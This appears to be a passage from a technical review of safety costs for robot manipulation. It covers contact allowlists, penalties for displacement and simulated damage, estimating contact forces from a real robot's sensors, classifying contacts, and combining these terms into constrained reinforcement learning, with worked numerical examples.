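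A label can also become wrong during the run. Suppose the robot has to put two mugs on a shelf. The first mug is the target until the fingers let go of it, and then it is a bystander that the robot could knock over while placing the second. SafeManip's contact rule exempts both mugs throughout because the task requires the robot to move both. KNOWS chooses a new target at each step, so it can start protecting the first mug once the policy's attention moves to the second. A cost can do the same without reading the policy's attention, by changing the first mug's role to bystander when the release phase ends. The fingers need a moment to withdraw, so the change should wait until they have lost contact with the mug.

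## Charging for displacement and damage

A robot can break a wine glass without touching it. If it swings a held jar into the glass, the contact record lists the jar and the glass, neither of which is part of the robot. If its forearm pushes a cereal box into a vase, the record lists a harmless-looking contact between the forearm and the box, then one between the box and the vase. A cost based only on contacts with the robot's own links misses both collisions. One fix is to count more objects as part of the robot. Another is to penalize how far objects have moved or how much damage they have taken, regardless of what touched them.

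### Treating the held object as part of the robot

A held jar moves with the gripper, so a program can treat it as one more link of the arm. Huang and colleagues do this when they score runs with SafeManip's contact rule. *WBAG* (2026) describes a filter that does the same while the robot is moving. It uses the shapes of the whole arm and the held object to correct a VLA model's commands before the arm carries them out. The paper's examples include two failures of AEGIS, the earlier filter that protects only the area around the gripper. In one, an upper link of the arm hits an obstacle, and in the other, the held object does.

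A hand-made stand-in for the gripper can't match the shape or angle of whatever the gripper is holding. A bottle gripped by the neck may reach 20 cm below the fingers. In *WBAG*'s tests, adding the held object's shape helped even when the filter already covered the whole arm.

Counting a held object as part of the robot causes trouble when the robot puts the object down. *Synergizing Efficiency and Reliability for Continuous Mobile Manipulation* (2026) points out that a planner with the object attached to the arm detects a false collision with the surface underneath, which keeps the gripper from reaching the right position. A cost would similarly penalize the contact between a mug and the shelf it is placed on. SafeManip avoids this by exempting the held object's contact with its destination. The 2026 paper also warns that a gripper can knock over its target just before the grasp or just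 after the release if the planner ignores collisions between them. The mug should therefore count as part of the robot only while the fingers hold it.

None of this helps with the pushed cereal box, because the robot isn't holding it. A designer could extend the robot's role to anything the robot touches, so that the box counts as robot while the forearm pushes it. But if the role passes through every contact, it soon reaches the table under the box, and then everything on the table. Stopping at furniture prevents this, but still misses a can that rolls away and hits a glass a second later, because the can is no longer touching anything that counts as robot. A planner has to predict such chains, as IMPACT does with its sampled pushes, whereas a cost can measure what happened to the glass afterward.

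### How far bystander objects move

The easiest effect to measure in a simulator is displacement, the distance between an object's starting and current positions. *ManipulaTHOR* (Ehsani, Han and colleagues, 2021) used an early measure of this kind. The simulated robot had to find an object in a kitchen, pick it up and carry it to a given place. The paper reported both the ordinary success rate and the rate of success without disturbance, which excludes runs in which the robot hit or moved anything else.

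The robot succeeded in 68.7% of runs with types of object it had trained on, but in only 39.4% did it succeed without disturbing other objects. With new types of object, the figures were 62.1% and 32.7%. Nearly half of the successes therefore disturbed something, which is unsurprising because the reward included nothing for leaving other objects alone.

The measure also counts necessary movement as a disturbance. In one of the paper's sample scenes, a bowl hides the tomato that the robot has to fetch, so the robot must move the bowl first. Every successful run in that scene would therefore count as disturbed.

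For SafeVLA-Bench's 5 mm limit on bystander movement, Fan and colleagues define the signal at step $t$ as

$$s_t=\max_{i\in B}\,\lVert x_i(t)-x_i(0)\rVert ,$$

where $B$ is the set of bystander objects and $x_i(t)$ is the position of object $i$. A run breaks the rule if $s_t$ reaches 5 mm at any step. They chose this limit to separate touching an object from pushing it.

The policies broke the limit in 9.7% of the LIBERO runs where it applied and 4.7% of the RoboCasa-365 runs. The rate varies considerably between policies with similar success rates. On LIBERO-Spatial, a set of tasks in which the robot moves a bowl to a plate, GR00T-N1.7 succeeded in 97.5% of runs and pushed a bystander too far in 25.5%, while InternVLA-M1 succeeded in 98.0% and pushed one too far in 7.0%. In videos of 40 runs on a low-cost real arm, Fan and colleagues saw a bystander move in five runs, four of which also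 failed at the task.

In at least three-quarters of these violations, the object moved less than 50 mm. About 8.2% of all LIBERO runs broke the 5 mm limit, and raising the limit to 50 mm reclassifies 6.4% of all runs as safe. A push that short might be harmless for a box of cereal in the middle of a table, but it could send a vase off the edge of a shelf.

### One push, many steps

Displacement lasts much longer than force because an object stays where the robot left it after the pushing stops. In runs that broke the 5 mm limit, the longest unbroken stretch over it had a median of 42 steps on LIBERO and 47 on RoboCasa-365, or a little over two seconds. For forces above 200 N, the median was one step on LIBERO and four on RoboCasa-365.

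If a designer turns the rule into a cost by adding one point for each step over a limit, a typical displacement on LIBERO adds 42 times as many points as a typical force peak, although the force peak may have done more harm. A push early in a run also adds more points than the same push near the end, because more steps follow it.

Ni, Ehsani and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Disturbance-Free Visual Mobile Manipulation*, avoid this by charging for the change in displacement. In a follow-up to the kitchen task, they add up the distances of all objects except the target from their starting points, call the sum $d_t$, and subtract from the reward at each step

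$$\lambda\,(d_t-d_{t-1}).$$

The penalty applies once, when an object moves. If the object moves back, the term becomes negative and the robot recovers the earlier penalty. Without a discount, the intermediate changes cancel, and the total penalty is $\lambda$ times the displacement at the end of the run. The robot can therefore move a bowl aside to reach a tomato without a net penalty, as long as it puts the bowl back.

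With a discount factor of 0.99, a robot that puts an object back doesn't quite recover the full penalty for moving it. At the $\lambda$ of 15 per metre, the penalty for moving a bowl 10 cm is 1.5 points. If the robot returns the bowl 50 steps later, it recovers about 0.9 points, discounted back to the time of the push. The trained robots did learn to move objects and put them back, in about 5% of runs.

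The penalty helped only when Ni and colleagues added it late. Robots that learned the task first and then trained with the penalty succeeded without disturbance in 46.5% of runs, compared with 35.5% for robots that never had it and 10.5% for robots that had it from the start. Most of the training attempts that included the penalty from the start failed completely. In these, the robots picked up the target, collected the reward for doing so, and ended the run about seven steps later, before they could bump into anything.

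*Beyond Task Success* (2026), which proposes ways to diagnose robot policies, measures the movement of the wrong objects by final displacement and by total path length. Some hypothetical cases show that the choice of measure can reverse a verdict.

| What happens to a bystander box | Final displacement | Largest displacement | Path length |
|---|---|---|---|
| The robot pushes it 10 cm and leaves it | 10 cm | 10 cm | 10 cm |
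| The robot moves it 10 cm aside, then puts it back | 0 cm | 10 cm | 20 cm |
| The arm jostles it 4 mm back and forth, 20 times | 0 cm | 0.4 cm | 16 cm |

Apart from the discount, Ni and colleagues' penalty depends on the first column, and the SafeVLA-Bench rule depends on the second. Final displacement suits cluttered kitchens, where moving things aside is often part of the job. But it ignores whatever happened on the way, including a glass that the robot knocked over and stood up again. Path length counts jostling that the other measures miss, but it penalizes most heavily the careful robot that puts back what it moved.

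### What displacement leaves out

The 5 mm rule checks only an object's position, so it may miss a pan that spins in place and ends up with its handle over the edge of the stove. *RoboPRO* (Li, Eret and colleagues, November 2026), a benchmark, covers this case by counting a collision if any non-target object moves more than 1 cm or turns more than 0.1 radians (just under 6 degrees).

Li and colleagues object to benchmarks that flag or count contacts, because these treat a 2 mm nudge to a cup the same as knocking it off the table. Their own rule allows the nudge but is still a yes-or-no test, so a cup that slides 2 cm and a cup that falls to the floor each count as one collision. A cost function can distinguish these cases by adding a penalty for each centimetre the cup moves beyond the limit.

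Fixed furniture needs a separate test because a robot can push on a cabinet with its full strength without moving it. Li and colleagues therefore also count a collision with fixed furniture if the force stays above 10 N, a twentieth of the 200 N ceiling in SafeVLA-Bench. They set their displacement thresholds empirically.

The larger problem is that distance is a poor measure of harm. A tea towel brushed by the forearm may swing several centimetres without damage. A wine glass that tips over and shatters on the spot may move only 5 cm, for which Ni and colleagues' penalty would deduct 0.75 points, half as much as for sliding a cereal box 10 cm. Displacement rules also exempt the target, because the robot is supposed to move it, so crushing the paper cup is still not penalized.

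### Computing damage from contact force

Balaji, Bahety and colleagues (2026), in *OOPSIEVERSE*, penalize damage itself. Their software, DamageSim, gives the robot and every object in a simulation a health score that starts at 100 and falls with damage. The score never recovers, whereas the robot can undo an object's displacement by putting it back. An object with several parts has the score of its most damaged part.

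Ordinary robot simulators don't model cracks or dents, so DamageSim estimates mechanical damage from the contact forces. It distinguishes a blow, which changes an object's motion, from a squeeze, which presses on an object that can't get away. At each physics step, the program takes every contact force $\mathbf{f}_k$ on a part and the direction $\hat{\mathbf{a}}$ in which that part is accelerating. It splits each force into a piece along that direction and a piece across it:

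$$\mathbf{f}_{\parallel,k}=(\mathbf{f}_k\cdot\hat{\mathbf{a}})\,\hat{\mathbf{a}},\qquad \mathbf{f}_{\perp,k}=\mathbf{f}_k-\mathbf{f}_{\parallel,k}.$$

The program then adds up the sizes of the pieces:

$$F_{\parallel}=\sum_k\lVert\mathbf{f}_{\parallel,k}\rVert,\qquad F_{\perp}=\sum_k\lVert\mathbf{f}_{\perp,k}\rVert .$$

$F_{\parallel}$ represents impacts and $F_{\perp}$ represents squeezing. Because the program adds force magnitudes, forces from opposite sides don't cancel. If two fingers squeeze a cup between them with 20 N each, $F_{\perp}$ is 40 N, even though the net force on the cup is about zero.

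The load on the part is a weighted sum, and damage begins when the load passes a threshold $E$:

$$\varepsilon=\alpha F_{\parallel}+\beta F_{\perp},\qquad d=\Lambda\,\max(\varepsilon-E,\;0).$$

$\Lambda$ is the amount of health lost for each newton over the threshold. The program subtracts $d$ from the part's health and repeats the calculation at the next step. Balaji and colleagues set the numbers by hand for each object, including these:

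| Object | $\alpha$ (blows) | $\beta$ (squeezing) | Threshold $E$ | Health lost per newton over, $\Lambda$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wine glass | 1 | 0.5 | 15 | 100 |
| Bottle of beer | 1 | 0.5 | 15 | 100 |
| Bottle of wine | 1 | 0.5 | 50 | 100 |
| Plate | 1 | 0.5 | 50 | 10 |
| Bag of flour | 0.1 | 0.1 | 150 | 100 |
| Robot | 0.01 | 1 | 70 | 0.2 |
| Default | 1 | 1 | 30 | 0.1 |

Suppose a robot sets a plate down too fast. For one step, the counter pushes up on the plate with 48 N as the plate stops, and two fingers grip it from the sides with 6 N each. The plate's fall is slowing, so its acceleration is upwards. The counter's push therefore gives an $F_{\parallel}$ of 48 N, and the grip gives an $F_{\perp}$ of 12 N. The load is $48+0.5\times12=54$, which is 4 over the threshold. The plate loses $10\times4=40$ points, and its health falls to 60. If this happens again at the next step, its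 health falls to 20.

The same forces would destroy a wine glass in one step. A load of 54 is 39 over the glass's threshold and would remove 3,900 points, and even a load of 16 removes all 100. For brittle objects, the health score is little more than a per-object force limit. For sturdier things, it behaves more like gradual wear. The robot, for example, loses 2 points for each step in which something presses on it with 80 N.

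The damage from a steady press depends on the number of steps per second, as does ManiSkill-HAB's running total of force, so a designer who changes the simulator's time step also has to adjust $\Lambda$.

DamageSim applies the same idea to heat and water in OmniGibson, one of the two simulators it supports. A laptop starts to lose health when more than 20 particles of liquid touch it or it gets hotter than 50°C. The score can therefore register a spill, which a limit on contact force would miss.

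### What robots did with a damage score

Balaji and colleagues subtracted the damage from the task reward and trained robots on three tasks. They counted a run as safe if the robot completed the task and every object's health stayed above 95.

The clearest test of the mechanical part was placing a plate on a counter. The task reward depended on the distance to the goal, so a robot trained on that reward alone learned to drop the plate, the fastest way to lower it, and completed almost no runs safely. A robot trained with the damage penalty learned to set the plate down gently and completed over 80% of runs safely.

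In another task, a robot had to move a cup of water. Before the extra training, it completed every run, but only 20% of them safely. Afterwards, it completed 100% safely. This is the largest improvement for a robot that already knew its task, but the hazards were liquid and electrical, so the result is weaker evidence about contact forces. The third task was to put a cereal box on a shelf among bottles and a wine glass. Training raised safe completion from 13% to only 33%.

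In all three tasks, the same formula determined both the penalty and the final score. The results show that robots can learn to avoid damage as defined in DamageSim, but not whether real plates would break.

Balaji and colleagues also tested GR00T, a VLA model from NVIDIA, without extra training. For this test, they used a stricter standard and counted a run as unsafe if there was any damage.

| Task | Completed | Completed safely | Average health |
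|---|---|---|---|
| Open a microwave door | 92% | 4% | 34 |
| Open a single door | 92% | 32% | 51 |
| Turn on a microwave | 92% | 12% | 41 |
| Turn on a stove | 88% | 8% | 0.2 |
| Move food from counter to microwave | 20% | 20% | 29 |

All the percentages are multiples of 4, which fits 25 runs per task better than the 30 that the paper gives, so the 4% for the microwave door is presumably a single run. With an average health of 34, the damage was probably worse than very minor scrapes. The 4% alone doesn't establish this, because one step with a load slightly over the threshold is enough to make a run unsafe. In the last row, every completed run was safe, yet the average health was only 29, so the failed runs must have done most of the damage, which a score based only on successful runs would leave out.

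The real-robot trials used a different training method. Balaji and colleagues recorded people steering the simulated robot, discarded every recording in which any object's health fell below 95, and trained a policy to imitate the rest. They compared it with a policy trained on recordings by people who could not see the health scores. Each policy controlled a real Franka Panda arm in 10 attempts to shelve the cereal box and 10 to pour water.

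In 20 attempts each, the policy trained on the filtered recordings completed 15, 13 of them without visible harm, while the other policy completed 14, only one of them without visible harm. Unsafe behaviour, such as toppling a fragile object or spilling water on a laptop, fell from 15 attempts to 3, a difference too large to attribute to chance. But a rule against moving bystander objects would also have caught the toppled bottles, so the trials don't test whether 15 N is the right threshold for a wine glass.

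### Harm without intentions, and its price

A damage cost doesn't need a list of permitted pairs, a task phase or a guess at the robot's intent. It penalizes breaking a glass, whether the glass hits a held jar, a pushed box or the floor. It also applies to the target, so it penalizes a gripper for crushing the paper cup. Contact that objects can tolerate adds no penalty. In the shelving task, the policy trained on filtered recordings more often pushed the cereal box towards a paper bag and kept it away from the glass, although this meant touching the bag. Nobody had to specify that this contact was allowed. The scene included a bag of flour, which, according to the table, could take a blow of 1,500 N before losing any health.

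The drawback is that someone has to choose four numbers for each object. The table gives a bottle of beer the same threshold as a wine glass and less than a third of the threshold for a bottle of wine, which is implausible for real bottles. Uncatalogued objects get the default values. A wine glass with those values would lose only 4 points from a 70 N blow, so the run would still count as safe. Balaji and colleagues describe their formulas as approximations and suggest that language models could fill in the numbers. That would save work, but someone would still need to check the numbers against real breakages. The score also deducts the full penalty when damage is the purpose of the task, as in cracking an egg.

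The damage penalty can also come too late to warn a learner. A wine glass under a load of 14.9 has perfect health, as if the robot had never touched it, but at 16 it is destroyed. A force limit somewhat below the breaking point would penalize the robot earlier, but would also penalize some harmless contact. Displacement can also give a warning that damage cannot. If the arm gently slides a vase until half its base hangs over the edge of a shelf, the vase still has a health of 100, but it passed the 5 mm limit long before it reached the edge.

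## Telling contacts apart with a real robot's sensors

A simulator identifies both bodies in every contact, so a cost can look up the pair. A real robot's sensors measure how hard something is pushing on the arm, and a program has to work out what is pushing and where. A policy trained entirely in simulation doesn't need this step, because the cost is used only during training. But anyone who wants to train on a real arm, or check how a policy behaves on one, has to infer the pairs from the sensor readings.

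### Sensors that measure totals

A wrist force-torque sensor sits between the arm and the gripper and measures force in three directions and torque around three axes. After the program subtracts the effects of the weight and inertia of the gripper and its load, the remainder is the sum of the forces and torques from all outside contacts on them. If the forearm hits a shelf, the sensor doesn't measure that contact, because it only measures loads beyond the wrist.

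Joint-torque sensors cover the whole arm. *Learning Physical Interaction* (2026), a survey, explains that contact anywhere on the arm affects the joint torques, but that separating it from gravity and motion takes an accurate model of the arm. The program subtracts the torque that the model predicts from the torque it measures:

$$\tau_{\text{measured}}-\tau_{\text{model}}\;\approx\;\sum_i J_i^{\top}F_i .$$

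$F_i$ is the force at contact $i$, and $J_i^{\top}$ converts it into torques at the joints. The robot measures only the sum.

Many arms have no torque sensors, so their programs must estimate torque from motor current. According to *FACTR 2* (2026), these estimates are very sensitive to errors in the model of the arm, including its friction. In their survey *Robot Collisions* (2017), Haddadin, De Luca and Albu-Schäffer recommend setting the detection threshold above the largest false reading seen while the arm moves freely. This prevents false alarms, but the robot can then miss a light contact that could tip a vase.

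With a single contact, the joint torques can also show which link was touched. A push on the fourth link twists the first four joints but not the later ones, so the program looks for the last joint that registers the push. This fails if the gripper is pressing on something at the same time, because that force can reach every joint and hide a contact on the forearm. Haddadin and colleagues assume one collision at a time and say that a robot's internal sensors alone cannot separate several contact forces.

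### One reading for two contacts

Suppose a gripper presses a jar onto a shelf with 20 N, and the jar also leans on a wine glass, which pushes back sideways with 5 N at a point 10 cm above the shelf. A simulator would list two contacts, but the wrist sensor measures one total force of about 20.6 N, only 0.6 N more than it would without the glass.

The glass also changes the direction of the force, but friction with the shelf could push the jar sideways with the same 5 N. The glass adds 0.5 N·m of torque, which the shelf alone would produce if its 20 N acted 2.5 cm off centre, as when a slightly tilted jar rests on one edge. With both effects present, the shelf alone gives the same six force and torque readings as the shelf and glass together.

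*Contact Force and Joint Torque Estimation Using Skin* (2017) explains that a six-axis sensor's six readings can determine the six unknowns of a single contact beyond the sensor. With more contacts, many combinations of forces fit the readings, so the paper's method chooses the smallest forces that fit. If either of two contacts could account for a 10 N push equally well, the method assigns 5 N to each, even if one of them carries all 10 N.

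Extra sensors can help tell contacts apart in some cases. *Mixture of Flow Matching and Particle Filter for Proprioception-Based Online Contact Estimation* (2026) combines joint torques with a force sensor at the base of the arm to estimate one or two contacts. It allows at most one contact per link, so it can't handle the held jar, which touches both the shelf and the glass. Molchanov, Kroemer and colleagues (2016) used tactile sensing to detect and locate contact between a held tool and its surroundings. A contact located 10 cm up the side of the jar would suggest that the jar is touching the glass.

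None of these sensors can measure a contact between two objects that the robot isn't holding. If the forearm pushes a cereal box into a vase, the arm meets slightly more resistance, much as it would from a heavier box.

### Ignoring the forces the task needs

*Sensorless Collision-Detection Method Exploiting Static Redundancy for Robustness to Manipulation Forces* (Okabe and Honda, 2026) separates task forces from collisions by direction. Tightening a screw takes a push along the screw and a twist around it. On a six-joint arm, these can produce only certain combinations of joint torques. The method ignores those combinations, however large, and reports a collision if the remaining torque exceeds a threshold. It works like an allowlist of force directions instead of contact pairs, and needs only joint positions and motor currents.

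In a simulation with a two-joint arm, the method detected a 1.4 N collision halfway along the last link but missed a 1.2 N collision at the same point from a slightly different angle. At that angle, the collision produces the same joint torques as a task force of about 0.6 N at the tip. A two-joint arm whose task uses one direction has only one spare combination of torques that can reveal a collision. A six-joint arm tightening a screw has four, so a collision is less likely to go undetected.

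The method also doesn't detect excessive force in a permitted direction. A robot could strip the screw without being flagged, so a cost would still need a force band.

### Which signals a real robot can supply

Fan and colleagues listed the nine signals that the eight rule families in SafeVLA-Bench use, and graded how hard each would be to measure on a real robot. "Direct" means an ordinary arm already provides the signal. "Recalibrate" means common sensors can provide it, but someone has to calibrate them and adjust the limit.

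| Signal | How a real robot could measure it | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Gripper touching an object | Gripper status or finger width | Direct |
| Highest joint torque | Torque sensors or motor current | Direct |
| Arm touching itself | Joint angles and a model of the arm's shape | Direct |
| Force between arm and furniture | Joint-torque estimate and a model of the scene | Recalibrate |
| Force between held object and furniture | Wrist sensor, corrected for the object's weight and inertia | Recalibrate |
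| Highest force in any contact pair | The larger of the two force estimates above | Recalibrate |
| Tilt of the held object | Wrist angle, while the grip is firm | Recalibrate |
| Height of the held object | Gripper height, while the grip is firm | Recalibrate |
| Movement of bystander objects | Cameras or markers that track each object | Added sensor |

"Recalibrate" seems too optimistic for the three force signals, because calibration can correct the size of a reading but can't divide it between the shelf and the glass. Fan and colleagues acknowledge that hardware measures a combined force instead of a separate peak for each pair of objects in contact, and that sensors on the robot miss contacts between two other objects. They add that measuring the force between arm and furniture may require tactile skin or instrumented furniture if the arm lacks joint-torque sensing.

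The signals that are easy to measure, self-contact and joint torque, reveal few of the problems. Among unsafe successes on the simulated kitchen tasks, the arm touching itself accounts for at most 3% and joint torque for none. The three force rules account for between 48% and 70%, depending on the policy.

### The trial on a low-cost arm

Fan and colleagues then tried their rules on an SO-101, a low-cost arm with five joints, a gripper and two cameras. It has no wrist or joint-torque sensors, and its motors' load readings are uncalibrated, so the team had to drop the three force rules and the joint-torque rule. The tilt rule didn't apply because the packages were sealed. The team also left out the rule against the arm touching itself, despite its "direct" grade, because they had not validated a model of this arm's shape.

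That left two of the eight rules, one against moving bystander objects and one against letting the target slip. One of the researchers judged both from video. The robot ran SmolVLA, a VLA model the researchers had fine-tuned on 200 demonstrations. It attempted each of four tasks ten times, such as putting a packet of butter in a box.

The robot succeeded in 26 of 40 attempts, but 4 of those successes broke a rule. In all four, the package slipped or fell too early but still ended up in the box, and in one the robot also moved another object. With so few runs, the 95% confidence interval for the share of unsafe successes is about 6% to 34%. The count also leaves out harm from force alone, so a run in which the gripper struck the table hard could still have counted as safe.

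### Intended and accidental contact with people

A related problem arises when robots work beside people, since a worker may take hold of the arm to guide it, or the arm may hit the worker by accident. The robot in *A Data-Driven Approach for Contact Detection, Classification and Reaction* (2021) uses neural networks to classify contact as intentional or accidental. It yields to intentional contact and moves away after accidental contact.

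Haddadin and colleagues divide collision handling into seven phases, from trying to avoid a collision to deciding what to do after it. The robot can detect a contact, locate it and estimate its force without knowing the task. But to classify the contact as accidental or intentional, it needs context, including what the robot and the person are doing. They mention in a footnote that robots handling fragile objects face the same collision problem.

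Golz, Osendorfer and Haddadin (2015) describe an early contact classifier in *Using tactile sensation for learning contact knowledge*. They derived features from the physics of contact and from recorded impacts, then trained a support vector machine on them, which learns a boundary between labelled groups of examples. They report high accuracy in simulation and on a real robot.

Zhang, Qian and colleagues, in *An Online Robot Collision Detection and Identification Scheme by Supervised Learning*, report that their classifier was 99.6% accurate within 20 milliseconds. They recorded the torques in seven joints 1,000 times a second while seven people touched the tip of a moving arm. They trained the classifier on 300-millisecond samples of 6,718 collisions, 7,346 intentional contacts and 13,633 stretches without contact.

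People staged all of the "accidental" collisions by striking the robot quickly with a soft hammer, and made the intentional contacts by pushing it gently with gloved hands. The collisions typically lasted less than 200 milliseconds and the pushes about 400. The classifier therefore learned to distinguish quick blows from slow pushes. That distinction usually makes sense for contact with people, but with objects the classifier could mistake necessary contact for harmful contact, and vice versa. Setting a mug down firmly produces a short, sharp force even though the task requires the contact, while a robot's forearm leaning slowly on a wine glass produces a force like a gentle push.

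More recently, *Real-Time Classification of Intentional and Unintentional Physical Contacts Using Joint Torque Patterns* (Human Robot Collaboration LAB, 2025) used similar signals to classify contact during manipulation. Its classifier computes features from joint positions, speeds and torques over windows of about 200 milliseconds, then combines the votes of many decision trees.

### Separating out the task's own contact

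In *Detection of Collaboration and Collision Events during Contact Task Execution*, Franzel, Eiband and Lee distinguish between contact the task needs, a person's deliberate contact, and collisions. A person first guides the robot through the task, and the robot then repeats it alone to record a reference. In later runs, the program compares joint angles, joint torques, wrist forces and the gripper's position and orientation with that recording. Contact that matches the recording counts as part of the task. If the difference exceeds a threshold, a support vector machine classifies the contact using 17 kinds of feature computed over 0.17 seconds of readings, such as the average reading, the speed of change and the work done.

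The classifier correctly identified 92.5% of contacts in recorded data, where the collisions were with a human-like dummy. Franzel and colleagues then had five people touch a robot rolling a paint roller over a table. Accuracy was again 92.5% for the one person who had helped produce the training data, but 84.4% for the four newcomers. The newcomers may have staged their collisions more cautiously, which would have made the collisions look like deliberate contact.

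The recording is the most useful part for a contact cost because it contains the task's own forces. But it only shows what normally happens, so if the jar leaned on a glass during the reference run, the same contact would later pass as normal. Small departures from the recording can also cause false alarms. In one test, a person disturbed the robot while it was sliding an object along a surface. When the tool met the object again with a bump, the program classified the bump as a collision.

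In most of this research, "intended" refers to the person's intention. In *LiHRA* (2025), a dataset for monitoring risk, intentional contact means a hand touching the gripper during a handover, and an actor stages the accidental collisions. *TATIC* (2026) tries to infer what a person wants when they push the arm to correct it. When a robot works alone in a kitchen, no person is touching it, so these labels don't indicate whether its elbow should be touching a glass.

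Some studies define intention by the task. DLR's *Toward context-aware contact classification using physics-based semantic knowledge* proposes a classifier that separates undesired collisions from the robot's intentional contact with its surroundings. Rakovitis, Origanti and colleagues (2026), in *Fast reprogramming and adaptive reproduction of contact-rich assembly*, use "intended" for correct alignment and "unintended" for misalignment. A peg touches the same part whether it is at the mouth of the hole or caught on the rim, so even a simulator's contact pair would not distinguish these cases.

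Rakovitis and colleagues argue that sorting contacts into intended and unintended with a threshold is too coarse for assembly, because it cannot establish whether tightly fitting parts have joined properly. Before inserting a part, their robot presses it against the other part with a small oscillating force and compares the pattern of wrist forces with one from a successful assembly. If the patterns match, the robot inserts the part. Otherwise, it tries to align the part again. The full system completed 83% of 47 assemblies, compared with 29.8% for an ordinary compliant controller. The system also adapts its control to unexpected forces, so comparing force patterns may account for only part of the improvement.

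## Combining the terms and training a policy on them

A designer who trains a policy in simulation can put the allowlist, the force bands, the tags and the effects on objects into one cost. A contact that the list forbids adds a fixed price. A contact that the list permits adds a charge only for force outside its band. A last term covers what happens to the objects:

$$c_t=\sum_{k\in K_t}\Big[(1-A_k)\,p_k+A_k\,\frac{\max(0,F_k-F^{\text{high}}_k)+\max(0,F^{\text{low}}_k-F_k)}{s}\Big]+\mu\,(e_t-e_{t-1}).$$

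$K_t$ contains the contacts at step $t$ that remain after filtering, plus every pair the phase requires. If the two bodies in a required pair are apart, the pair's force is 0 N. $A_k$ is 1 if the allowlist permits pair $k$ in the current phase and 0 if it doesn't. The penalty $p_k$ comes from the object's tag, $F_k$ is the force, and $s$ is the number of newtons outside the band that add one unit of cost. The effect $e_t$ could be the distance bystander objects have moved or the health they have lost, and $\mu$ is its weight.

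### A worked example

All the numbers in this example are invented. A robot takes a jar from a shelf and sets it on a counter, passing a toy and a wine glass on the way.

| Contact | Permitted force | Charge per step |
|---|---|---|
| Fingers on jar | 5–25 N | 1 unit per 10 N outside the band |
| Jar on counter | up to 30 N | 1 unit per 10 N outside the band |
| Forearm on toy | up to 10 N | 1 unit per 10 N outside the band |
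| Anything on glass | none | 8 units |

In run A, the robot grips the jar at 18 N for 60 steps, brushes the toy at 4 N for 5 steps, and sets the jar down at 22 N over 4 steps. Run B is the same except that the arm also clips the glass for one step. Run C is the same as run A except that the robot grips the jar at 45 N for 10 of the 60 steps. Nothing moves out of place in any run, so the effect term is zero. The last column adds one point for every contact at every step, counting the fingers as one body.

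| Run | Combined cost | Any-touch count |
|---|---|---|
| A: careful | 0 | 69 |
| B: clips the glass | 8 | 70 |
| C: squeezes the jar | 20 | 69 |

The squeeze in run C is 20 N over the limit, which adds 2 units per step to the cost for 10 steps. The any-touch count is the same for runs A and C, and the glass in run B raises it by less than 2%.

The effect term matters when every contact is within its band and something still goes wrong. Suppose the forearm keeps pushing the toy at 4 N until it falls off the counter and lands 90 cm from where it stood. The contact terms are all zero. If the effect term adds 1 unit of cost per 10 cm of displacement, the run's total cost is 9.

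The penalties also imply comparisons the designer may not have intended. Run C's penalty is two and a half times run B's, which makes sense if 45 N would crack the jar but not if the jar is steel. The penalty for touching the glass ignores force, so leaning on it gently for 10 steps adds 80, while a one-step blow that shatters it adds only 8. Penalizing each touch once, with an extra amount for force, would correct this.

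A single budget of 10 would allow a policy that clips the glass in every run. A separate budget of 0.08 for the glass would limit the robot to about one clip in 100 runs, however gently it held the jar.

### An earlier composite cost

Designers have combined charges like these for years. Erickson, Gangaram and colleagues (2019), in *Assistive Gym*, simulated robots that feed, wash, dress or scratch a person, jobs in which the robot or its tool usually has to touch the person's body. At each step, the program subtracts a weighted sum of seven costs from the task reward:

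| Cost | Weight |
|---|---|
| Speed of the robot's hand | 0.25 |
| Force on the person away from the place the robot is helping | 0.01 |
| High force near that place (above 10 N) | 0.05 |
| Food or water spilled on the person | 1 |
| Food or water entering the mouth too fast | 1 |
| Force of clothing on the body | 0.01 |
| High pressure from a large tool | 0.01 |

Each cost has a switch that turns it on or off for a given task. Pressure has its own switch because some tasks, such as lifting a person's arm, need a large force spread over a wide area.

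The two force costs distinguish contacts that a list of body pairs would treat alike. A spoon touches the head whether it reaches the mouth or pokes the cheek, so the program has to use the contact's position as well as the names of the bodies.

However, these weights can penalize a hard push in the right place more than the same push in the wrong place. Suppose both costs are in newtons and the high-force cost counts only the force above 10 N. A 5 N push then has a weighted cost of 0.05 on the cheek and 0 at the mouth, as one would want. But a 30 N push has a weighted cost of 0.3 on the cheek and 1.0 at the mouth. The mouth has the higher cost for any push above 12.5 N. It is worth calculating the costs of a few hard contacts by hand before training with weights like these.

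Erickson and colleagues also limited the strength of the robot's motors to make high forces less likely. Any gentleness in the trained robots may therefore come partly from weak motors as well as from the cost. A follow-up paper, *Assistive VR Gym* (Erickson, Gu and Kemp, 2020), had eight people interact with the simulated robots through virtual reality. This revealed significant, unexpected shortcomings in the originally released policies.

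### A weight that adjusts during training

Assistive Gym's weights stay fixed. Training under a cost budget $d$ instead uses a weight called a Lagrange multiplier, $\lambda$, which the program adjusts as it goes. The policy learns to maximize reward minus $\lambda$ times cost. After each batch of runs, the program compares the average cost $J_c$ with the budget and updates the multiplier:

$$\lambda\leftarrow\max\big(0,\;\lambda+\eta\,(J_c-d)\big).$$

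The step size $\eta$ sets how fast $\lambda$ changes. With $\eta=0.01$ and a budget of 2, an average cost of 12 raises $\lambda$ by 0.1, and an average cost of 1 lowers it by 0.01.

The jar example shows why this works only if necessary contact has zero cost. If delivering the jar earns 10 points, run A is worth 10 at any value of $\lambda$ because its cost is zero. Run B is worth 9.2 when $\lambda$ is 0.1 but only 2 when $\lambda$ is 1, so the policy shifts from B to A as the multiplier rises. With the any-touch count, A is worth $10-69\lambda$ and B is worth $10-70\lambda$. Both are negative once $\lambda$ exceeds about 0.145, so the best policy is then to leave the jar on the shelf.

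In *SafeVLA*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a VLA model with such a multiplier. (SafeVLA is a separate project from SafeVLA-Bench.) Their simulated robot has wheels and an arm, and its tasks are to find an object in a house, pick one up, or do both. Training started from SPOC, a model that had already learned such tasks by imitating millions of frames of expert behaviour.

An early version of the method has two costs. The object cost is 1 at any step in which one object moves or turns more than a set amount, and 2 if two or more do. The robot cost is 1 at any step in which the robot hits something on a list of objects that could damage it.

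SafeVLA doesn't penalize any other contact. The robot can lean on a wine glass without penalty as long as the glass doesn't move. Sweeping ten glasses off a table in one step incurs the same penalty as moving two. The object cost is meant to protect things unrelated to the task, so it presumably excludes the target. In terms of the combined formula, SafeVLA has a list of forbidden contacts and an effect term but no force bands. It would have little use for a band for the fingers, because picking up is a single command in this simulator and the policy can't control its grip.

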